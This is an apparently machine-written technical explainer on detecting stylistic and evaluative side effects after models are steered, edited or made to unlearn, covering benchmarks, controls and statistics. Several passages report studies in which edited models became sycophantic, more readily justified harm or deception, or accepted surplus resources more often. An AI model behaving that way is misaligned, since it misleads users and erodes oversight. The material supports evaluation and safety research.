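# Measuring changes in style and values after a language model is steered, edited or made to unlearn

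## How models are edited, and what can change by accident

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. A program picks one token and repeats the step. The network's output depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Developers often want to change one thing about a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For example, they may want it to flatter users less, or to lose the ability to recite information about dangerous viruses. A deliberate change of this kind is an *intervention*. The model is called the *base model* before the intervention and the *edited model* after it.

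The *target effect* of an intervention is the change its developer wanted, and every other change is a *side effect*. A colder tone, or advice that the base model would not have given, is much harder to notice than gibberish because each answer can look reasonable on its own.

### Activations and directions

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

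h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) comes from a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last vector. The intermediate vectors are the model's *activations*.

Most of the methods below rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If the hypothesis holds for a concept, then activations differ in roughly the same direction across pairs of texts that differ only in that concept, such as the same sentence in English and in French, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, list truthfulness, sentiment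 and refusal among the concepts for which researchers have found such directions. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built directions for 67 behaviours but could reliably steer only 52 of them in each of two Gemma models, and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Steering

Steering changes the activations while the model writes and leaves the weights alone:

h′ = h + αv

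The vector h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the direction and α sets the strength. To find v, the developer runs the model on two sets of prompts, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite, averages the activations over each set and subtracts the second average from the first. A negative α pushes the activation toward the opposite of the trait.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built steering vectors from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the answer letter at the end, A or B. They took the difference in activations at that letter, averaged it over many pairs and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. In one example, a user proposes eating nothing but dessert. Llama 2 7B generated a reply calling this a great idea when the sycophancy vector was added at layer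 13 with a multiplier of 2, and a reply recommending a balanced diet when the multiplier was −2.

Both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text to be worse at larger multipliers, so the researchers kept to a moderate range. Even in that range, the results were uneven. In Llama 2 13B, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction and modification) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, but adding the sycophancy vector lowered its score from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. The effect also depends on which tokens the vector is added to. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on the method, reports that adding it at later tokens of the prompt steered more strongly, but that changing the activations at the very last token reliably broke the syntax.

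Style can be steered in the same way. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) computes a style's vector as the mean activation for texts in that style minus the mean for texts in contrasting styles. If adding a vector can change a model's tone, a vector added for another purpose can also change it by accident.

### Concept erasure

Erasure takes a concept out of the activations. In its simplest form, with v of length 1,

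h′ = h − v(v·h)

The dot product v·h is the distance that h extends along v. Subtracting that much of v from h leaves nothing in that direction. With v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the distance is 3 and the result is (0, 4).

This removes one direction, but traces of the concept may remain in others. If the activations for texts about women and texts about men still differ on average somewhere else, a simple classifier can tell them apart. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. Many transformations achieve this. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance:

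h′ = h − S⁺PS(h − μ)

From right to left, the formula subtracts the mean activation μ and applies a "whitening" matrix S, which gives all directions equal variance and removes correlations between them. It then projects with P onto the directions that correlate with the concept, undoes the whitening with S⁺, and subtracts the result from h. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain projection is the special case where the activations already have zero mean and need no whitening.

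The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a nonlinear one may still recover the concept. "Least" refers to distances between activations, so the proof doesn't limit how much the model's text changes. A later method, SPLINCE, also preserves the relation between the activations and a chosen task, but it protects only what the developer specifies.

### Unlearning

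Unlearning changes the model's weights through further training, called fine-tuning. The developer collects a forget set, which represents the material to remove, and a retain set, which represents everything else. The training objective has one term for each set.

The direct approach to unlearning is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text in the forget set less probable. Some preference-based methods instead train the model to favour a substitute answer, such as "I don't know", over the original one.

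Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations that the weights produce. Following the description in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), its objective is to minimise

‖h′(forget) − c·u‖² + β‖h′(retain) − h(retain)‖²

averaged over the texts in each set. The developer draws the random vector u once and keeps it; c sets its size and β the weight of the retain term. The first term drives activations for the unwanted material to an arbitrary point, and the second holds all other activations where the base model had them. (The choice of u matters: Dang and colleagues put a concept's direction in its place and got behaviours that go with the concept.)

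Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried a closely related method with a more meaningful target. They subtracted the activations for "You are an expert at" some hazardous topic from those for "You are a novice at" it, and pushed the model along the difference. On their test of hazardous biology, the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, where guessing gives 25. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, it fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. But the model also lost its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so nothing in the training distinguished dangerous virology from the textbook kind.

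### Knowledge editing

Knowledge editing rewrites a single fact in the weights. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), by Meng and colleagues. To find where a model recalls a fact, they added noise to the subject's name, which spoiled the answer, and then restored activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, mattered most.

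ROME treats one matrix W in such an MLP as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the vector that "Space Needle" produces at that point, averaged over a number of short contexts. The value is what the layer passes on, including that the tower is in Seattle. To move it to Paris, the method searches for a new value z that makes "Paris" the likely answer. A second term in the search keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, to limit what Meng and colleagues call "essence drift". The new matrix is then

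W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (z − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, estimated from Wikipedia. The added part is a column vector times a row vector, which is what "rank-one" means, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) spells out. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly z, so the edit works for its own key. For any other key k₂, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀk₂. Unless that number is zero, some other subject receives a share of the Space Needle's new value.

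### Why side effects are to be expected

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax and answer format as well as in the intended concept. Subtracting their activations produces a direction that includes all of these differences. If the polite prompts in a collection are also longer, the politeness vector is partly a length vector. Panickssery and colleagues reduced this risk by varying only the answer letter between contrasting prompts.

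A clean direction can still overlap with others. Let w be the direction of a second concept, also of length 1. Steering by αv moves the activation along w by α(v·w), which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. Random directions are usually close to perpendicular. A bound proved by Dang and colleagues implies that a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has less than one chance in a hundred million of overlapping with a given concept by more than 0.1, where 1 is complete overlap. Directions for real concepts are more likely to overlap, because models learn them from human text, in which concepts occur together.

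*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering models along one of two axes of cultural values also moved them along the other. In legal scenarios, the unintended movement was 0.52 times as large as the intended one for a Llama model and 0.77 times as large for a Gemma model. This coupling may reflect real populations, since the two axes also correlate across countries in the World Values Survey (r = 0.474), but it is still a side effect for anyone who wants to change only one value.

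*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measures intended and unintended effects separately, by editing Llama 3.1 8B to swap one concept for another and then asking about a third. The paper's main method scored 0.56 on the target effect, but the edited model got 21 percent of the questions about the third concept wrong, counting only those it had answered correctly before. Another way of finding the direction to edit scored 0.35 on the target effect, and the corresponding error rate was 19 percent. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), unlearning has the same problem, because methods like RMU disturb activations regardless of which features they contain, and different kinds of knowledge occupy overlapping regions.

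Overlap cannot fully explain these side effects. The dot product is symmetric, so if only overlap mattered, steering towards either of two behaviours would change the other in the same direction. Ong and colleagues measured how steering each behaviour affects the others and found many pairs where this doesn't hold. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, while steering towards disclosure of uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Similarity between directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. A likely reason is that the later layers transform the altered activation, and the result may bear little resemblance to v.

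Finally, a model may pick up the style of the text used to edit it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made ten factual edits to Llama 3 8B with ROME and compared its free-form answers with those of the base model. The edited model's answers read more like an assessment form, with diagnostic labels, rating scales and disclaimers. Pope and colleagues suspect that the question format of the edit prompts caused this change, which could be tested by repeating the edits with differently phrased prompts.

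### Stylistic and evaluative drift

*Stylistic drift* is an unintended change in how the model writes, such as its tone, hedging, length or formality. *Evaluative drift* is an unintended change in what the model approves, condemns or recommends. To see the difference, suppose a developer has made a model unlearn a series of novels, and a tenant then asks it whether to tell the landlord about a small leak that has already been repaired.

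- **Base model:** "I know this is an awkward call to make. The leak has stopped, but water can stay under a floor for weeks, and damp wood rots. I would tell your landlord."
- **Same facts, cooler tone:** "The leak has stopped. Water can remain under a floor for weeks, and damp wood rots. Inform the landlord."
- **Same facts, different verdict:** "I know this is an awkward call to make. The leak has stopped, but water can stay under a floor for weeks, and damp wood rots. I wouldn't tell your landlord."

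The cooler answer shows stylistic drift, and the one with the new verdict shows evaluative drift. All three would get full marks on a test of plumbing knowledge. The two kinds of drift are not always this easy to separate. For example, "you might consider telling your landlord" is both gentler in tone and weaker as advice.

The model that Pope and colleagues edited showed both kinds of drift after ten edits to facts such as the capital of Albania. Its assessment-form manner is stylistic drift. It also endorsed dominance and maximising utility more often, and its answers more readily justified harm or deception, which are evaluative changes. Zephyr-7B's loss of virology knowledge is a side effect of neither kind, because it concerns what the model can answer. A change of tone is not a side effect when a developer adds a style vector to produce it.

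### Judge models, AUC and the false discovery rate

People cannot read and score a hundred thousand answers, so researchers often use a *judge model*, a language model that receives an answer with written instructions and returns a score or a preference. For example, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for how strongly they showed the steered behaviour. In a blinded test, the judge gets no indication of which model wrote the answer.

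*AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well a score separates the outputs of two models. It is the chance that a random output from one model scores higher than a random output from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When Pope and colleagues examined a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the differences they confirmed on one set of prompts had an average AUC of 0.59, which means the judge model's score put a pair of answers, one from each model, in the right order about 59% of the time.

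A researcher who tests for many differences at once will find some by chance. If two models are identical and the researcher tests 100 possible differences at the usual 5 percent threshold, about five will pass. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported differences that are not real. Pope et al. and Ong et al. both use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to hold this rate at 5 percent. The procedure sorts the candidates by p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no difference) and applies a stricter limit when fewer differences are reported. For example, a researcher can report ten differences out of 100 candidates only if the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.005 or lower.

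## Why benchmark scores can stay the same while behaviour changes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. To check for side effects, researchers usually run the base model and the edited model on the same benchmarks and compare their scores. Two common choices are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which a judge model grades the answers out of 10.

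A small set of benchmark questions can be enough to reveal heavy damage. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into a set of changes to a model's activations. The study used 14 requests and only 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. Averaged over the requests, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 64.1 to 46.3 percent, and the coherence of its reasoning, as rated by a judge model, fell from 4.57 to 2.24 on a five-point scale. With a request for an educational style, accuracy was 24.7 percent, about the same as guessing.

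Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found similar damage from LLMU, an unlearning method based on gradient ascent. After Llama 3 8B unlearned hazardous knowledge, its score fell from 65.1 to 51.2 percent on MMLU and from 8.07 to 5.17 on MT-Bench. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of an existing text. Lower is better, and 1 means perfect prediction. When they made Zephyr-7B unlearn biology, its perplexity on the same web text rose from 7.9 to 10.3 with RMU and to more than two billion with LLMU. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends small versions of popular benchmarks plus perplexity as a routine check, because many papers on steering either don't measure lost performance or underestimate it.

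An edited model can pass all of these tests and still write or judge differently. Opposite changes may cancel in the average. A multiple-choice answer may not show the reasoning behind it. The test may also not cover the trait that changed, or its prompts may not elicit the change.

### Opposite changes cancel in an average

Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the base model answers 700 of them correctly. After an intervention, 50 answers go from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. The edited model also scores 700, so accuracy has not moved, but 10 percent of the items have changed. In general, if *a* of N answers go from right to wrong and *b* go from wrong to right, then

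change in accuracy = (b − a)/N

share of items changed = (a + b)/N

If the two kinds of change are equally common, a larger benchmark doesn't help, because *a* and *b* grow together.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted how many answers changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when a model was compressed. They called these changes "flips". Compression makes a model cheaper to run, often by storing each weight with fewer bits, ideally without users noticing a difference. Across six storage schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the original model's, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers flipped. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the number of flips on MMLU by 43 percent.

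Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right balance, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and a random disturbance should therefore spoil more right answers than it repairs. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin between a model's first and second choices. When Llama 2 70B answered MMLU questions correctly, its first choice led the second by 0.76 in probability on average, compared with 0.43 when it answered incorrectly. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 13.2 percent of the wrong answers and 5.0 percent of the right ones. If the wrong answers changed at random, a third of those that changed would become correct, but the real share is usually higher.

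The same 4-bit model did worse at free-form writing, although its MMLU accuracy was within 1 percent of the original's. GPT-4 gave it 7.02 on MT-Bench and the original 7.43. Dutta and colleagues read the answers and found that the 4-bit model rambled more and followed instructions less well. When a user asked for only books published after 1980, it listed some from 1954. They caution that their reading was subjective and that a flip is only a warning, since it may never lead to a visible problem. Compression disturbs every weight a little, whereas steering and unlearning push the model in a chosen direction, so the flips they cause may not cancel out as neatly.

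Perplexity can also stay the same while a model's behaviour changes. If the base model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.2, the product is 0.04 and the perplexity is 5. If the edited model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the product and the perplexity are unchanged, although the first token has become twice as likely and the second half as likely.

Measures of social bias can also cancel. BBQ, a widely used test, includes questions that the context leaves open, so that the right answer is "unknown". *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gives its score as

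bias = (1 − accuracy)(2s − 1)

where *s* is the share of wrong answers that follow the stereotype. If *s* is one half, the score is zero whether the model gets 1 percent of the questions wrong or 60 percent. The paper compares models that play a persona with the same models' default behaviour, and concludes that personas redistribute bias rather than reduce it. It also has the models continue open-ended texts about different groups of people, and it separates the overall tone from the gap between groups. If a model becomes colder about everyone, only the overall tone changes. If it becomes warmer about one group and equally colder about another, only the gap does.

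Raedler, Li and colleagues, in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), found that aggregate metrics had hidden what steering did. They steered pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs that had nothing to do with stereotypes. A summary score could miss this difference. For example, the share of outputs that are both sensible and unbiased rises whether stereotyped or irrelevant outputs become rarer. Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more.

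### One token does not show how an answer is argued

A program often scores a multiple-choice question by reading the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and taking the largest. *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a paper on unlearning, scores MMLU this way. The model doesn't write an answer, and the score doesn't reflect how confident it is. If the probability of the correct option falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and each of the others rises to 0.2, the question still counts as correct.

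The tenant's question about whether to report a repaired leak could be made multiple choice, with option A for telling the landlord and option B for saying nothing. The base model and the model with the cooler tone would both choose A, so the test would miss the change in tone, although it would detect the changed verdict. It could also miss a weaker verdict, because a model that firmly recommends telling the landlord and one that only suggests considering it would both choose A.

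Many tests of a model's persona reduce its answer to a single "yes" or "no". Pope and colleagues point out that two models can give the same word but hedge, justify or frame the rest of their answers differently. A knowledge edit can change a model's free-form answers while barely changing its persona scores.

Having the model write out its reasoning helps only if someone also scores the reasoning. Sprejer and colleagues scored it in the Auto Steer experiment and found a correlation of about 0.3 between an answer's coherence and its correctness, so correctness accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in coherence.

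### A fixed test covers only the traits its authors chose

*SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark for detecting side effects, separates the behaviour that a developer steers from a set of secondary behaviours that may shift as a result. It covers only secondary behaviours chosen in advance, so a change in any other trait goes unmeasured. Similarly, OpenAI's release tests for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not cover sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. Tests of general ability cannot make up for these omissions, since developers can change a model's moral judgements and leave its general ability intact.

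Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, cover far more ground. Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, compares 23 methods on 15 metrics. One metric measures the target effect: GPT-4o-mini rates from 0 to 2 how clearly an answer expresses the intended concept. Three others measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The remaining eleven measure side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, bias (two scores), resistance to jailbreaks and needless refusals. For each of these, *d* is the loss compared with the unsteered model, as a fraction of the metric's range. The composite side effect is the plain average:

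D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁)/11

The baseline prompt was a short instruction that another language model had written for each concept. On both of the Gemma 2 models in the study, any activation steering method that produced stronger concept expression than this prompt also produced a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength from token to token, raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the 9-billion-parameter model, with a composite side effect of 0.12. For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the target effect.

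An improvement makes *d* negative, so a gain on one metric can offset a loss on another. To see whether the equal weights mattered, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When all weightings were equally likely, more than 99.8 percent of the draws for each model had no other method that beat the prompt on both target effect and side effects. That share fell to 88.6 percent for the smaller model and 92.1 percent for the larger one when the draws favoured weightings concentrated on a few metrics. The comparison with prompting is therefore fairly robust for these eleven metrics.

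The bias and refusal scores cover a small part of evaluative drift, but none of the metrics measures tone. GPT-4o-mini scores language quality from 0 to 2 and is instructed to consider only fluency. It gives 0 to incomprehensible or repetitive text, 1 to text with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 to text that is "fluent and almost perfect". All three answers to the tenant would probably get a 2, and so would a longer or more evasive answer that read well.

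Tests of unlearning have a similar gap. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) groups their measures under forgetting, preserved utility, efficiency and robustness. A test usually pairs a forget set with questions about knowledge that the model should keep. TOFU, for example, uses questions about 200 fictitious authors, some of whom the model has to forget. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines TOFU and two other popular benchmarks in one framework with 16 metrics. Most of these measure whether the model still knows or recites the forgotten text, whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data, or whether the model remains useful. The fluency metric is a classifier that detects gibberish, used mainly to check answers about the forgotten material.

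Some papers look at the writing more closely. In *CRISP* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 rates the fluency of generated text from 0 to 2. *ICU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, also uses a 0-to-2 score, mainly to detect models that no longer produce readable answers. Dang and colleagues considered accuracy too coarse to show whether text is grammatical and coherent, so they had a judge model compare outputs in pairs. Pushing activations along a concept's direction instead of a random one often gave better text on hazardous topics but worse text on MMLU questions.

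*Learning What to Forget* measures how often a model repeats word sequences and how often a judge prefers the unlearned model's answer to the original model's (the win rate). The original model's win rate against itself is 0.5 by construction. A model with a completely different tone would also score 0.5 if the judge liked both models' answers equally. The paper does not penalise rates above 0.5, because its purpose is to detect a loss of quality. Measures like these can show that a model's writing has got worse, but not that it has become colder, blunter or more cautious while remaining good.

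### The prompts may not bring out the change

Even a suitable measure detects a change only if the test includes a prompt that produces it. Yang and colleagues tested steering methods with the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With most methods, the smaller Gemma model expressed the concept about as strongly in the other languages as in English, but 9 of the 13 methods reduced fluency more than they did in English. Steering with a simple difference between average activations lowered fluency by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the other languages, so a developer who tested only in English would have seen less than half of the larger loss.

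An unlearned model may seem fine until the forgotten topic comes up. *RA²* (2026) measures the overlap between an unlearned model's short answers and the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 100. On one set of questions based on MMLU, the unlearning method RMU scored 49.2 and the paper's own method scored 49.0. When material from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, came before the MMLU questions, RMU's score fell to 28.0 and the other method's to 43.7.

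Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched systematically for prompts that standard tests lack. They define a knowledge hole as a well-formed question that the base model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer. They examined four unlearning methods, including RMU on Zephyr-7B.

For the first search, a language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. If the forget set contains instructions for mixing a bomb's ingredients, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. The second search used reinforcement learning. A separate model wrote questions, the unlearned model answered them, and a judge model scored each exchange. A valid question that led to a gibberish answer received the highest score, 10, and the question writer received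 extra reward for variety. Ko and colleagues kept only questions that scored 10, then removed invalid questions, questions answerable from the forget set, and near-duplicates. These removals reduced 1,627 questions for RMU to 75.

The RMU model scored almost as well as the base model on standard tests. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5 to 57.4 percent and its MT-Bench score from 7.26 to 6.96, while its TruthfulQA score stayed at 55.3 percent. But on the 75 questions from the second search, 98.7 percent of its answers got the lowest possible grade, 1 out of 10. The base model averaged 7.7 on the same questions and never got a 1.

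The highest failure rate among the four methods, 98.7 percent, corresponds to 74 of 75 questions. The search kept these questions because the model had already answered them with gibberish, so a rate near 100 percent is expected and doesn't show how often ordinary questions fail. The result does show that a model can fail on many such questions while its benchmark scores hardly change. The keyword questions are a fairer test because nobody selected them for failure. RMU failed on 45.7 percent of 105 keyword questions, and the other three methods failed on 31.7 to 75.2 percent of 161. These questions are still close to the forgotten material, so they don't give a failure rate for everyday use either.

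An answer with a grade of 1 is typically incomplete or gibberish. If standard benchmarks can miss failures this obvious, they can also miss a change of tone that appears only on certain topics. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses hand-built questions and reports preliminary evidence of knowledge holes in models that also process images.

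Ko and colleagues added the discovered questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning with LLMU. Failures on the keyword questions fell from 38.5 to 8.1 percent, but a new search found another set of questions, and the model failed on 87.1 percent of them. After a second round, failures on the keyword questions rose to 65.2 percent. Each run of unlearning caused failures on different questions, so a set of prompts that exposes the damage in one edited model may miss it in the next.

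## Designing a comparison that can detect a small change

Every instrument for measuring side effects depends on the same experiment. The base model and the edited model answer the same prompts, and a judge model, a group of people or a formula compares the answers. If the edited model scores 0.1 lower for warmth on a four-point scale, the cause may be the intervention, chance or a difference in software. The way the researcher set up the experiment determines whether anyone can tell which.

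### Equal conditions for both models

The two models should differ only in the intervention. Both should get the same prompts, including any hidden instructions before the user's message, and the same decoding settings, which determine how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature zero, for example, the program always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures raise the chance of picking a less probable one. Pope and colleagues sampled from both models at temperature 1.0, cut each answer off at 112 tokens and stored both models' weights with 8 bits per number.

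The base and edited models should also run on the same server instance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied how fine-tuning on harmful advice changes two small models, for example whether they decline offers of more resources or influence than a task needs. An unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances, so a 3-point gap between models run on different instances could come from the servers rather than the intervention.

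A comparison can miss a change even when both models run with the same settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the fine-tuned model declined extra resources 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. If users will run a model in both modes, the comparison should cover both.

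The researcher also needs a rule for unfinished answers. Kaplan's original model almost never reached its token limit, but the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30 percent of the questions, and the version trained on harmful advice did so on 40 percent. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked the questions again, and a later experiment suggested that this had hidden part of the change.

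Because both models answer the same prompts, the researcher can subtract their scores prompt by prompt. Almost any model answers a message about a bereavement more warmly than a question about tax, and the subtraction removes that variation between prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains why this paired comparison is more sensitive than a comparison of two averages. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates that comparing a compressed model with its original on MMLU takes 3.6 times as many questions without pairing.

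### Four controls

The simplest control compares the base model with itself, treating a second set of its answers as if they came from an edited model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran this check on 40 model configurations. On the questions about extra resources, two samples from the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Ten such cases would have meant that the intervals were too narrow.

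This control rules out sampling and scoring noise as the explanation for a difference, but not variation in the intervention itself. Kaplan also measured drift inside the model, along directions for traits such as honesty. Choosing different prompts changed these measurements by 1 to 3 percent of the full shift, but repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed changed some of them by about 20 percent. A claim about a method, rather than one edited model, therefore requires several runs of the intervention.

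For steering, a second control adds a random direction of the same length as the steering vector, to test whether any push of that size would have had the same effect. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, tried planes made of two random directions. Five of six models showed little or no effect, but Qwen2.5-3B changed erratically, so testing one random direction in one model is not enough. Ong and colleagues found almost no effect from random directions, but they checked only six combinations with one seed.

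A random direction is a weak control because it is nearly perpendicular to every concept the model represents. A stricter control is an unrelated edit by the same method, such as steering towards another concept or unlearning a harmless topic with the same training recipe. It separates the effect of the chosen content from the effect of the method. In Kaplan's study, this control was the version trained on correct medical advice. Its refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 points lower than the original model's for Llama 3.1 8B and 31 points lower for Qwen without reasoning. Comparing the harmful version only with the original would have led readers to blame the harmful content for damage that fine-tuning on good advice also does. The comparison with the original still matters because the lost refusals affect users whatever the cause.

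The last control is to plant a change of known size and check whether the test detects it. Without this control, a null result could mean that the model didn't change or that the test was too insensitive to detect the change. Pope and colleagues planted personas by instruction and recovered them, but a persona is a large change, so recovering one is weak evidence that a test can detect small ones. Kaplan planted graded changes by varying the harmful share of 6,000 training examples. In Qwen without reasoning, a harmful share of 25 percent lowered the score by 4.7 points, too little for the test to detect, while 50 percent lowered it by 15 points, which the test detected easily.

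The size of a planted change is known only for the conditions in which it was measured. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) tested two shortcuts that make a model cheaper to run, with predicted losses of 0.59 and 1.05 rating points. The instrument ranked them correctly, but the measured losses were about twice the predictions because the new run used different decoding settings and added multi-step problems. A first check on simulated data takes fewer resources. Before measuring any model, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) ran its main statistics on simulated data, once with no effect and once with an effect of known size.

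### Several intervention strengths

A real side effect should usually grow with the strength of the intervention, while noise should not. Ong and colleagues steered each behaviour at five strengths, drew four answers per prompt at each strength, and had a judge model score all 20. They fitted a straight line to each prompt's scores against strength, and used the average slope over 96 prompts as their measure of the side effect. They used only strengths at which the text stayed readable, so that they would not mistake gibberish for a change in behaviour.

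Testing at several strengths can also reveal a threshold. Kaplan found no detectable drift in Qwen with reasoning on at harmful shares up to 75 percent, but a drop of 8.7 points at 90 percent. Testing only at 75 percent would have suggested that the model does not drift.

A straight line fitted to the scores can miss some effects. Ong and colleagues steered both towards and away from a behaviour. If steering in either direction makes the answers colder, the effects cancel and the slope is zero. They tested for curvature and found it in 12 to 23 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Most of the curvature was slight, but plotting the average score at each strength is easy and would show the cases where it was not. For unlearning, a developer can save the model at several points during training and compare each version with the base model.

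### Choosing the prompts

A prompt set should contain at least three kinds of request. Everyday requests, ideally sampled from real use, show how much an ordinary user would notice. Prompts near the edited concept show whether the damage spreads to neighbouring topics, as it did in the unlearned models that Ko and colleagues examined. Prompts that invite judgement, such as the tenant's question about the leak, can reveal evaluative drift.

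Pope and colleagues' tests of the model that had unlearned Harry Potter show how much the choice of prompts matters. They tested 135 candidate differences on statements about personality and values, and none passed. On unfinished Wikipedia sentences about professions, religions and similar subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 passed. The unlearned model more often left blanks, answered vaguely or got facts wrong. None of the differences mentioned Harry Potter.

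Ong and colleagues wrote prompts that could elicit a behaviour without naming it. A prompt for measuring refusal, for example, should be one that a model might reasonably refuse, without asking it to refuse. Their six sets of prompts ranged from vague requests ("Book me a flight.") to questions about hacking techniques. Before generating any answers, they took 16 prompts per set at even intervals from a larger pool, so nobody could pick the prompts that gave striking results. Sixteen prompts per set were enough to estimate an overall average across the sets but not to locate an effect in one of them. When they split the data in half, the part of each effect that was specific to a set correlated at only 0.28 between the halves.

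Each kind of prompt and each trait is still worth reporting separately, with enough prompts in each, because averaging over everything dilutes local changes. If warmth falls by 0.3 on one of three equally large sets of prompts and stays the same on the others, the overall fall is 0.1. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found a drop of only 2.6 points across seven traits combined, which was within the noise, even though one of the traits had fallen by about 18 points.

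Prompts should also leave room for the score to rise or fall. When Qwen reasoned before answering, Kaplan's judge model gave the top score of 7 to 97 percent of the answers from the version trained on correct advice, so the scores could hardly have improved.

### Repeated answers are not independent

Several answers per prompt show more reliably how a model usually responds, but ten answers to one prompt provide less information than one answer to each of ten prompts. For example, if a question about a bereavement happens to make the edited model respond coldly, it will tend to do so in all ten answers.

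The *design effect* measures this loss. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the scores of two answers to the same prompt,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

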